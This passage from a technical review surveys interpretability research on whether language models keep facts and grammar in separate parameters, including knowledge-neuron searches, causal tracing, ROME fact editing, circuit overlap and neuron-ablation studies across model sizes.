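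The researchers then took the neurons in the first MLP layer that mattered most for the ordering task and measured how much updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged less than 0.0001. Ordinary text therefore disturbed those neurons much less in the larger model.

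Huang and colleagues argue that some small models would never learn the rare part of a text, even with unlimited data. They prove this for the simple network, and training it ten times longer didn't help. They only extrapolate the claim to language models, because they trained those for about 50,000 steps and didn't test any trained for far longer than usual. They also suggest that adding more examples of a task may take fewer resources than building a larger model. That fits the earlier case of the 124-million-parameter model, which learned the rule for "only" and "ever" once its training text had a few thousand more examples.

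### Frequency and what else matters

Much of the apparent divide between grammar and facts seems to come from how common each is. Models learn common grammar before rare grammar, and the same is true of facts. Small models struggle with rare rules of any kind.

The strongest evidence that frequency isn't the only reason comes from the phrase "let alone". "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. Scivetti and colleagues tested whether models understood this implication, and whether they knew the grammar of "let alone" and three similar phrases. An example of the grammar is that "let alone" normally needs a negative, so "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd. Pythia-12B learned the grammar of these phrases well before their meaning, though it eventually scored 96.5 percent on meaning. The 410-million-parameter Pythia scored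 52.0 percent on meaning, close to guessing, although even very small models did well on the grammar.

The grammar and the meaning belong to the same phrases, so the frequency of the phrases can't explain the gap, but the frequency of the relevant evidence might. A model can learn about negatives from many other expressions, whereas the meaning test also depends on the fact that larger rocks are harder to lift. Scivetti and colleagues note that their grammar and meaning tests draw on different parts of the language. They also found that the model's gains on meaning tended to coincide with its gains on EWoK's questions about physical relations (a correlation of 0.48) but were almost unrelated to its gains on BLiMP.

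Counting how often a sentence or phrase appears is too crude a measure of how much practice a model gets. A better measure would be how much of the text helps to teach the same thing. A model that learns agreement from "the dogs are" can apply it to "the theorems are", so nearly every sentence gives it more practice. But it can't work out Anya Briar Forger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Most grammar differs from most facts in this way, with exceptions on both sides. Some idioms have to be learned individually, as birthdays do, while many different examples can teach a model that animals usually have fur.

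If that is right, a larger model's extra parameters should go to whatever is most useful among the things a smaller model had to leave out. Many of these will be rare facts, but others will be rare constructions and skills, and none of these studies measured the proportions. The interference in small models also casts some doubt on the claim that facts and grammar have separate parameters, because it means learning one thing can damage another. The larger OLMo models showed much less interference, but Huang and colleagues measured only a selected group of neurons for one artificial task. They didn't test whether the same neurons also helped with grammar or recalled facts.

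## Finding and editing facts and grammar with the same tools

To learn whether a model keeps facts and grammar in different parameters, researchers have to find the components of a trained model that produce a particular answer and change them. They developed the main tools by studying facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. When another group used the same tools on grammar, many of the results looked similar to those for facts, which raises doubts about what the tools had shown about facts.

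### MLP layers as keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that the formula for an MLP layer, $g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})W_{\mathrm{out}}$, works almost exactly like a memory. If $k_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $v_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

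Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. The better the input $x$ matches the neuron's key $k_i$, the more of its value $v_i$ the layer adds to the running total. Geva and colleagues proposed that each key captures a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description and says that a layer usually has four times as many neurons as $x$ has numbers. The smaller standard version of BERT has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or about 37,000 in all.

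The formula applies to any MLP layer, so it isn't evidence that the layer stores facts. One key might match "Space Needle" and have a value that favours "Seattle", while another might match plural nouns and have a value that favours "these".

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues argued that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on just two to five neurons, usually in the top layers. They found these neurons with a method called integrated gradients. Suppose a neuron normally has the activation $\bar w$ when BERT fills the gap in "The capital of Canada is ___". The method sets the activation to zero, raises it back to $\bar w$ in small steps, and measures at each step how strongly a further increase would affect $P$, the probability of "Ottawa". Adding up these effects gives the neuron's score:

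$$\alpha=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\gamma\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\gamma=P(\bar w)-P(0)$$

The second step holds if only this neuron's activation varies. The score is then how much the probability of "Ottawa" would fall if the neuron's activation were zero. A high score means the answer depends on the neuron, but other answers may depend on it too, and the fact itself may be stored elsewhere.

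The search repeats this for several wordings of the same fact. It keeps neurons that reach at least 20 percent of the highest score in at least 70 percent of the prompts, then adjusts the 70 percent threshold until two to five neurons remain. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of how the search works.

### Tracing "Seattle" through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a different method, causal tracing, to find which activations matter for a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give a worked example with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It takes three kinds of run:

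- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves every activation.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the lists of numbers that represent "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", the four tokens of the name. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the model compute the rest. If the probability rose to 0.4, say, that activation would have recovered 43 percent of what the noise destroyed.

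Repeating the last run for every token and layer maps where information about Seattle passes through the model. In practice, when researchers trace MLP layers, they restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in this example.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the top layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle") in the middle layers, where restoring a single activation recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at the subject token came from MLP layers. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

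Meng and colleagues then restored activations in the lower layers while holding the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. This removed the effect of the restored activations, but holding attention fixed instead did not. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

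### Changing "Seattle" to "Paris"

A trace follows activations. To test whether the parameters of these MLP layers store the fact, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME, which rewrites one matrix, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, in one layer. It treats the whole matrix as a memory of the kind $\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}$. The key is now the full list of neuron activations, where Geva and colleagues gave each neuron a key of its own. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

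1. It runs the model on "The Space Needle" after 50 short random openings and averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name. This average, $k_*$, is the key for the Space Needle.
2. It searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the model continue with "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the edited model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
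3. It changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new output.

Writing $W$ for the matrix, the last step is

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes which keys commonly occur together, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and leaves $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, as intended. For a different key, the added term is small if that key has little in common with $k_*$. The edit is simple, but it is spread widely. In GPT-2 XL the matrix has about 10 million entries, and the formula alters nearly all of them slightly. So even on this account a fact doesn't sit in a few parameters of its own.

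Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false facts. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Method | New answer beats the old one | Same, in other wordings | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

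Further training also changed the answers for many similar subjects, and editing knowledge neurons barely worked. ROME did well on all three tests. Its edits could also affect sentences quite unlike the original. After Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it treated the tower as being there when asked how to reach it from Berlin.

ROME worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, as the traces had suggested. When the researchers edited attention at the late site, the model gave the new answer to the original wording but not to paraphrases. They took this to confirm that the middle MLP layers store facts.

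### Two neurons for "this" and "these"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, asked whether these methods would also locate grammar. If they did, we would learn little about what makes facts special by finding one in an MLP layer. The researchers took sentence pairs from BLiMP, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for neurons that affected the choice of determiner (here, "those" or "that").

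Researchers put each of 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun into 1,000 sentences. A neuron in the tenth layer turned up in every combination with "these" or "those" and in none with "this" or "that". A neuron in the eleventh layer turned up in 93 percent of combinations with "this", 75 percent of those with "that", and none with "these" or "those".

Niu and colleagues used some judgement in choosing the second neuron. Their appendix lists another neuron, in the last layer, that turned up in about 90 percent of the combinations with "this" or "that". They excluded it because it also had a strong effect in a few combinations with "these", and because silencing it did not affect singular words consistently.

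Setting the plural neuron's activation to zero made plural words such as "these", "two" and "several" less probable and most singular words more probable. Words that go with either number, such as "the", changed little. The search had used only four determiners, so the neuron evidently had a broader role. "Scattered" also became less probable, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The word occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

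#### How similar facts and grammar looked

Both the grammar neurons and the fact neurons were mostly in BERT's top layers. To compare them further, Niu and colleagues measured how much the pattern of neuron scores stayed the same from prompt to prompt. They scaled each of $n$ patterns to length 1, stacked them in a matrix and used its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, to calculate

$$R_1^2=\frac{\sigma_1^2-1}{n-1}$$

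This is 1 if all the patterns are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The table averages the scores in their appendix, with the range in brackets. The grammar scores are for agreement between determiners and nouns, and the fact scores cover 34 kinds of fact:

| Model | Grammar | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 (0.55–0.67) | 0.52 (0.21–0.87) |
| GPT-2 | 0.18 (0.15–0.24) | 0.55 (0.27–0.76) |
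| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 (0.24–0.48) | 0.46 (0.16–0.80) |

In BERT, the grammar scores fall well within the range for facts, as Niu and colleagues report. In GPT-2, every grammar score is below the lowest score for facts. The layers also differ. For one type of agreement in GPT-2, where the noun has to match an earlier "that" or "those", 21 of the 30 neurons Niu and colleagues list are in the first layer. The close resemblance between facts and grammar in BERT may therefore not apply to other models.

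The score also measures how consistent a pattern is across prompts, not how few neurons it involves. A pattern spread over thousands of neurons would score 1 if it were the same for every prompt. Finding both facts and grammar in the top layers doesn't show that they use the same parameters, because they could use entirely different neurons within a layer of 3,072.

#### Large changes in probability, few changed answers

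Silencing the neurons rarely changed which word BERT rated as more likely. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 percent on the main set of pairs, and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three other sets. Probabilities can change a lot without changing which word is more likely. For example, if "those" has a probability of 4 percent and "that" has 0.1 percent, halving the first and quadrupling the second still leaves "those" five times as likely. BERT evidently had enough information about grammatical number elsewhere to rate the correct word higher.

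Edits to fact neurons often failed too. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that such edits produced the new answer in 47.86 percent of cases with one model and dataset but only 1.66 percent with another. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5.2 points for grammar, because the fact edits were meant to install a particular new answer, while the grammar experiment only removed a neuron's contribution. Both results show that a few high-scoring neurons rarely determine an answer on their own.

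#### Traces and edits for grammar

Niu and colleagues then applied causal tracing to agreement in GPT-2 XL. The early site in the MLP layers and the late site in attention no longer stood out. For agreement between subject and verb, the MLP layers had their strongest effect at layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked at about layer 25. Facts about birthplaces also departed from the original pattern, because the MLP layers had a second, weaker effect at the late site.

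These traces are weaker evidence than they look, because the average effects plotted for birthplaces and subject-verb agreement are only a few millionths, compared with 0.087 for the strongest activation in the original study. Differences that small may be mostly noise. The effects for determiners and nouns are larger, up to about 0.015, and that trace also lacks the two sites.

ROME made the intended change in at least 96.37 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and in every case in LLaMA-2, but Niu and colleagues wanted to know whether anything followed from the change. They used two tests:

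- In the reversal test, they edited a statement about a capital city and then asked about it from the other direction. If an edit makes Ottawa the capital of Italy, the model should complete "The capital of Italy is" with "Ottawa".
- In the synonym test, they edited a person's field of work and then asked for the person's occupation. If Anaxagoras now works in linguistics, the model should call him a linguist and no longer a philosopher.

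Both models did much worse on these tests than on the edited sentences. In one example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Yao and colleagues had found a similar weakness in editing methods generally. Edits carried over to rephrased questions about 90 percent of the time, but only about half the time to questions that required a further inference. For instance, after an edit changes someone's university to Harvard, the model should also answer that the person studied in Boston.

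Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The synonym failures support this well, but half of the reversal test seems unfair. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, a model passes only if it completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy", even though the edit didn't specify that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. Meng and colleagues had already reported that their editing method, ROME, changes a fact in only one direction, and that the reverse statement needs a separate edit. One could read this as evidence that models store the two directions separately, rather than that they store no facts.

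A related problem is that the grammar edits are too specific to show where a model stores a rule that applies to every noun. Niu and colleagues edited a model to follow "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", and found that it still used "are" after "The pilots". But ROME uses a key for one subject and is designed to leave others unchanged. Meng and colleagues count it as a success when an edit to Pierre Curie's profession doesn't change that of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

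### Tracing a fact to one layer and editing it in another

Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing directly. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work better at that layer than elsewhere. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the MLP layers and then tried to change it with ROME at each of nine layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

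$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. At layer 6, the one ROME normally uses in GPT-J, their correlation with edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all nine layers, tracing alone explained 1.6 percent of the variation in edit success, while the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent.

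Tracing predicted editing success poorly partly because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict. The high scores are stronger evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit than the poor prediction is. Traces placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet an edit at layer 6 still changed the answers.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a corrupted prompt, and they tested editing methods besides ROME. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results matched editing success best when the edit used the same noisy prompts as the trace.

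Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing both pointed to the middle layers, but they compared averages over many facts. Such averages can show which layers are generally good for editing without showing where any one fact is stored. Meng and colleagues also suggested that a model could store a given fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so.

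#### Why a successful edit doesn't reveal where a fact was

Suppose GPT-J answers "Seattle" mainly because of layers 16 to 20. An edit at layer 6 can still add a list of numbers to the running total that leads later layers to favour "Paris" over "Seattle". ROME searches for such a list. The edit doesn't change the parameters in layers 16 to 20, which may still hold the old answer. So a successful edit shows that a change at layer 6 can control the output, but the original fact may have been in another layer or in several.

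The mathematics of ROME doesn't depend on an MLP layer either. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME is based on the observation that any matrix can act as a memory that maps keys to values. The researchers used it on several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Because ROME can write a new fact into many kinds of matrix, a successful edit to one of them doesn't show that training had stored the old fact there.

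Hase and colleagues interpret tracing as showing where activations carry information about a fact, and they think it is still useful for that. For example, tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. But as with probes, finding information in an activation doesn't identify the parameters that supplied it.

### The case for MLP layers

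Despite these results, MLP layers may be important for recalling facts. The experiment that held their outputs fixed is stronger evidence than a successful edit, because it shows that the restored information had its effect through the middle MLP layers. Edits to late attention also failed on paraphrases where MLP edits worked. In the capacity experiments that split each MLP layer into 32 experts, the experts must have held most of the facts.

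Editing methods have continued to rely on MLP layers. Meng and colleagues extended ROME to edit thousands of facts at once by spreading each change over several MLP layers. Garcia and colleagues replaced a transformer's whole MLP layer with one built to hold a corrected list of facts. In their tests with artificial facts, this worked almost perfectly even when they changed 10 percent of the list, while the scores of earlier methods fell to as low as about 30 percent. An MLP layer can therefore serve as a replaceable store of facts, at least when researchers build it for that purpose.

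It seems much less plausible that each fact has a few neurons to itself. Garcia and colleagues note that designs with facts in individual neurons store far fewer facts than trained models do. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL has about 3,200 parameters, which at 2 bits per parameter could hold the details of over 130 of the invented people in the capacity experiments. Using a whole neuron for one city would waste nearly all of that space, so a model could store more if many facts shared many neurons.

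The evidence from grammar is also limited, because Niu and colleagues tested only agreement, between determiners and nouns, subjects and verbs, or pronouns and the nouns they refer to. Agreement is common and often depends on a single nearby word. The rules for question words, or for where "ever" can appear, might involve quite different parts of a model.

The methods could also account for some of the similarity. A search restricted to MLP neurons can only find MLP neurons. It may also tend to find neurons in the top layers whatever the task, because those neurons affect the final probabilities most directly. To check this, one could run the same search on something that is neither fact nor grammar, such as a memorised string of random tokens. If the neurons were in the same layers, their position would be weak evidence of how a model organises its knowledge.

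Model size may matter too. In LLaMA-2, silencing the neurons for subject-verb agreement changed the probabilities of verbs by at most about 20 percent, while some changes in GPT-2 exceeded 200 percent. Niu and colleagues think each neuron has less effect in a larger model. LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, was the largest model in any of these comparisons, and it is small by the standards of 2026.

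A more useful test of whether facts and grammar are separable is to change a fact and then test the model's grammar. Meng and colleagues came closest to this by measuring how varied the edited model's writing was. The score fell only slightly after a ROME edit, from 626.6 to 621.9, although 15 volunteers found the text somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited by constrained further training. The measure can detect repetition, such as the "medicine medicine medicine" that GPT-2 XL wrote after an edit with another method, but it would miss grammatical errors such as "the dogs is".

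## Whether grammar and other abilities use separate circuits

In people, the brain areas that process language respond strongly to sentences and only weakly to arithmetic, music or computer code. Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as the computations that take place in these areas, which handle both sentence structure and word meanings. If a language model had developed a similar division, different kinds of grammar task would share components, while reasoning and factual recall would mostly use others.

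### Silencing a "language network"

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas in a brain scan. They gave 18 models 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 invented words, along the lines of "LUT REE UMLY LOND". After each transformer block they recorded the model's list of activations, and they call each number in the list a unit. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per list, so it has 131,072 units. For each unit they calculated

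$$t=\frac{\bar a_S-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240+s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the average sizes of its activation for sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ measure how much those sizes vary. The units with the highest $t$ make up the model's "language network".

In ten of the models, they then silenced the top 0.125 to 1 percent of units (about 160 to 1,310 units in Llama 3) by setting their activations to zero. Silencing 0.125 percent lowered scores on BLiMP, SyntaxGym and a set of language-understanding tasks by 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. Silencing the same number of random units lowered them by 0.1. When they silenced the top 1 percent of units in a Mistral model, it continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they silenced random units instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

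A model that writes "foolfoolfool" probably couldn't answer a trivia question either. All three benchmarks test language, so the lower scores show that the units matter, but not that they matter only for language. The effect was somewhat selective within the language-understanding tasks, as scores fell much more for judging whether a sentence is acceptable than for judging whether a passage answers a question. AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched for units specialised for other abilities, but found units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and units for understanding other people's thoughts in only four.

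### Two objections to the method

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that this experiment doesn't establish a language network, partly because it sets activations to zero. A unit's activation is seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing it gives later blocks an input unlike any they received in training. The model may fail for that reason, whatever the unit normally does. Replacing the activation with the unit's average does less harm. Hanna and colleagues prefer to replace it with the unit's activation from a similar sentence, which keeps the value within the normal range.

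Hanna and colleagues also object that the search may have found outliers, which they think a search based on differences in activation tends to pick. These neurons can have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and merely rounding these values can ruin a model. Large activations alone shouldn't give a unit a high score, because multiplying all of its activations by 20 leaves $t$ unchanged. But an outlier that responds slightly and consistently more to sentences could still score highly, and silencing it would do far more damage than its role in language would suggest. The random units are a poor control for this, since a random 1 percent of units would include few of the outliers.

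Even without these problems, silencing units can show only that a model needs them for a task, not that they are enough to do it.

### Finding a circuit

Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. They treated a model as a network of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and MLP layers, with each component connected to every later one. For each task, they paired an ordinary prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is".

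To test a circuit, they run the model on the ordinary prompt but replace everything that passes along connections outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the result for the intact model, $m_C$ for the circuit and $m_\emptyset$ for a model that runs entirely on the corrupted prompt. If these are 0.7, 0.55 and −0.5, the circuit recovers $1.05/1.2$, or 88 percent, of the model's performance.

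Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\nabla_{v}\,m$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ measures how strongly a small change in the input to $v$ would affect $m$. They averaged $\nabla_v m$ over several points between the two prompts, much as in the search for knowledge neurons. They then kept the fewest top-ranked connections that gave a faithfulness of at least 85 percent.

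They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families:

| Task | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" |
| Pronoun gender | Formal | "Maria said that": "she" |
| Words like "ever" | Formal | "The customer that the managers liked has": "never", not "ever" |
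| Word categories | Formal | "Roses are a type of": "flower" |
| Invented plurals | Formal | One "trult", two: "trults" |
| Giver and receiver | Functional | Alice and Bob go to a shop, and Alice gives water to: "Bob" |
| Entity tracking | Functional | What is in Box F, after a list of boxes |
| Coloured objects | Functional | What colour the textbook is, after a list of objects |
| Later year | Functional | A war that began in 1842 ended in 18–: "43" or later |
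| Country and capital | Functional | "France, whose capital,": "Paris" |

Only one of the functional tasks, naming a country's capital, is factual recall. Hanna and colleagues also ran it in reverse, from capital to country. In the other four, the model gets the answer from the prompt or compares numbers. The formal group also includes something close to a fact, "roses are flowers", which could appear in an encyclopedia as easily as in a dictionary.

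### Little overlap anywhere

Hanna and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 1,000 connections each that share 200 of them would score $200/1{,}800$, or 0.11. The median score was 0.11 both for a formal task paired with a functional one and for two functional tasks. It was only slightly higher, at 0.15, for two formal tasks.

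These scores are low but above chance. Two random circuits that each contain 2 percent of a model's connections would score about 0.01. Differences in circuit size also limit the scores. The agreement circuit contained 0.71 percent of the connections on average and the coloured-objects circuit 3 percent, so they would score only 0.24 even if the larger contained all of the smaller. Still, nothing here looks like a single grammar network. The highest score, 0.43, was for the two directions of the capital task. The three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27 with one another.

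The functional prompts are also written in English, so the functional circuits might include some parts that process grammar. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks, plain arithmetic in Llama 3 and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average.

Every circuit in every model included all the MLP layers, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran between MLP layers, at every depth. This is evidence against treating MLP layers as a fact store that isn't needed for grammar. But this search treated each MLP layer as a single component. When Hanna and colleagues repeated it for individual neurons, overlap was generally low between all tasks.

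### One circuit on another's task

In a second comparison, there was more separation between grammar and other abilities. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. The median was 0.11 between different formal tasks and 0.14 between different functional ones. When a circuit from one group was run on a task from the other, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into the same group. This was also true for circuits made of whole components or of neurons.

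Hanna and colleagues regard this as evidence that formal and functional abilities are partly separate. They prefer this measure to simple overlap because it gives more weight to the most important connections. The separation is modest, though, since a circuit for one grammar task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another (median 0.11).

There is less evidence about facts. In this comparison, the two capital tasks formed a pair separate from both groups. In another, which measured how much of one circuit is contained in another, they grouped loosely with the formal tasks. Capitals are among the most common facts in training text, so a model might handle a rarer fact, such as the founding date of a small museum, differently.

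A more basic limit is that the search can leave out components the model needs to produce the answer. For the capital task, the corrupted prompt replaces France with another country, such as Italy, and keeps the grammar the same. Components that help the model predict a city name after "whose capital," produce nearly the same output for both prompts, so $z'_u-z_u$ is close to zero and the search leaves them out. The resulting circuit contains the components that distinguish Paris from Rome, and it could share nothing with a grammar circuit even if the model needed grammar to produce the answer.

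### Agreement shares units, but most grammar does not

The low overlap between formal circuits suggests that a model may use several mechanisms for grammar rather than one. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this with all 67 types of BLiMP pair and seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each type, they selected the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, measured by the same $t$ that AlKhamissi and colleagues used.

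The selection was consistent. When they split the sentences for one type into halves and searched each half separately, the two searches agreed on between 63 and 95 percent of the units. They then compared different types from the same category of grammar, where chance would give an overlap of about 1 percent:

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
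| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Agreement of words like "herself" | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Question words and similar gaps | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Words like "ever" | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that the three kinds of agreement also share units with one another, and that the pattern holds in Russian and Chinese. Outside agreement, how many units two rules share depends much less on the linguists' categories. Two rules about quantifiers share no more units than a rule about quantifiers and a rule about something else. No unit in any model was among the top 1 percent for all 67 types.

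Question words and "ever" largely depend on different units from agreement. Niu and colleagues tested only agreement, so the similarity between fact neurons and grammar neurons may not hold for the rest of grammar. An experimenter who removed some facts and found agreement intact would still have to check question words and "ever" before concluding that grammar was unaffected.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also dealt with part of the outlier problem. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them ungrammatical at random and repeated the search. Searches on the two halves of the data now had 1.03 percent of units in common, close to the 1 percent expected by chance, so the method doesn't pick the same outliers regardless of the sentences. Setting the units for a type of grammar to zero lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, against 1.7 for random units. The drop was still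 larger than for random units when they replaced the activations with averages instead of zeros. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the clearest separation so far. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. For each task, they estimated the importance of every MLP neuron, again by comparing prompts that differ slightly but need different answers, and kept the most important 0.1 percent.

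Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, and tasks of different kinds 3.0 percent. Han and colleagues then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on the others. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on tasks of the same kind and 2.5 points on the rest. The language neurons were the most selective:

| Neurons disabled | Fall on tasks of the same kind | Fall on other tasks |
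|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

When Han and colleagues disabled language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but still mostly reasoned correctly. Disabling the physical-reasoning neurons instead caused the models to draw wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences.

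Han and colleagues disabled a neuron by giving it the activation it has for the alternative prompt. A neuron that handles grammar would have nearly the same activation for "65 + 16" and "86 + 16", so the swap would barely change it and arithmetic would seem not to need it. But they got similar results with average activations and with zeros, which don't have this weakness. Zeroing is usually criticized because it can make a neuron look more important than it is, but that is a minor concern here because the striking result is how little the other tasks suffered.

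Silencing these neurons also reveals more about parameters than silencing the units in the two earlier experiments. Each of those units was one number in the running total, to which many components contribute. An MLP neuron has its own parameters, so if two tasks depend on different neurons, they depend at least partly on different parameters. The experiment therefore supports the idea that some grammar has its own place in a large model, though it leaves out attention.

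The results don't cover the contrast between grammar and facts, because none of the 46 tasks is plain factual recall. The closest tasks involve physical reasoning, where a model might have to know that a calm lake reflects sunlight and ploughed earth absorbs it. This is the kind of common sense EWoK tests. Five of the eight language tasks also concern agreement, the part of grammar in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the most sharing. A set of tasks with more rules about question words or quantifiers might have produced a much less unified language group.

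Han and colleagues suggest that models separate abilities because learning one would otherwise disrupt another. That fits the interference Huang and colleagues measured in small models, but neither study shows that interference causes the separation.

### Subtracting structure and meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, looked for separation in another way. They mainly used DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and about 2,000 short sentences in 96 grammatical patterns. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. Averaging the model's activations for many sentences with the same pattern should cancel out their meanings and leave their shared structure. The researchers call this average a syntax centroid. To get a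 meaning centroid, they averaged the activations for translations of a sentence into six languages, including Arabic and Turkish. The translations share the sentence's meaning but not its English structure.

If $X$ is the list of activations for a sentence and $S$ its syntax centroid, they removed the part of $X$ that points in the direction of $S$:

$$X\;\rightarrow\;X-\frac{X\cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

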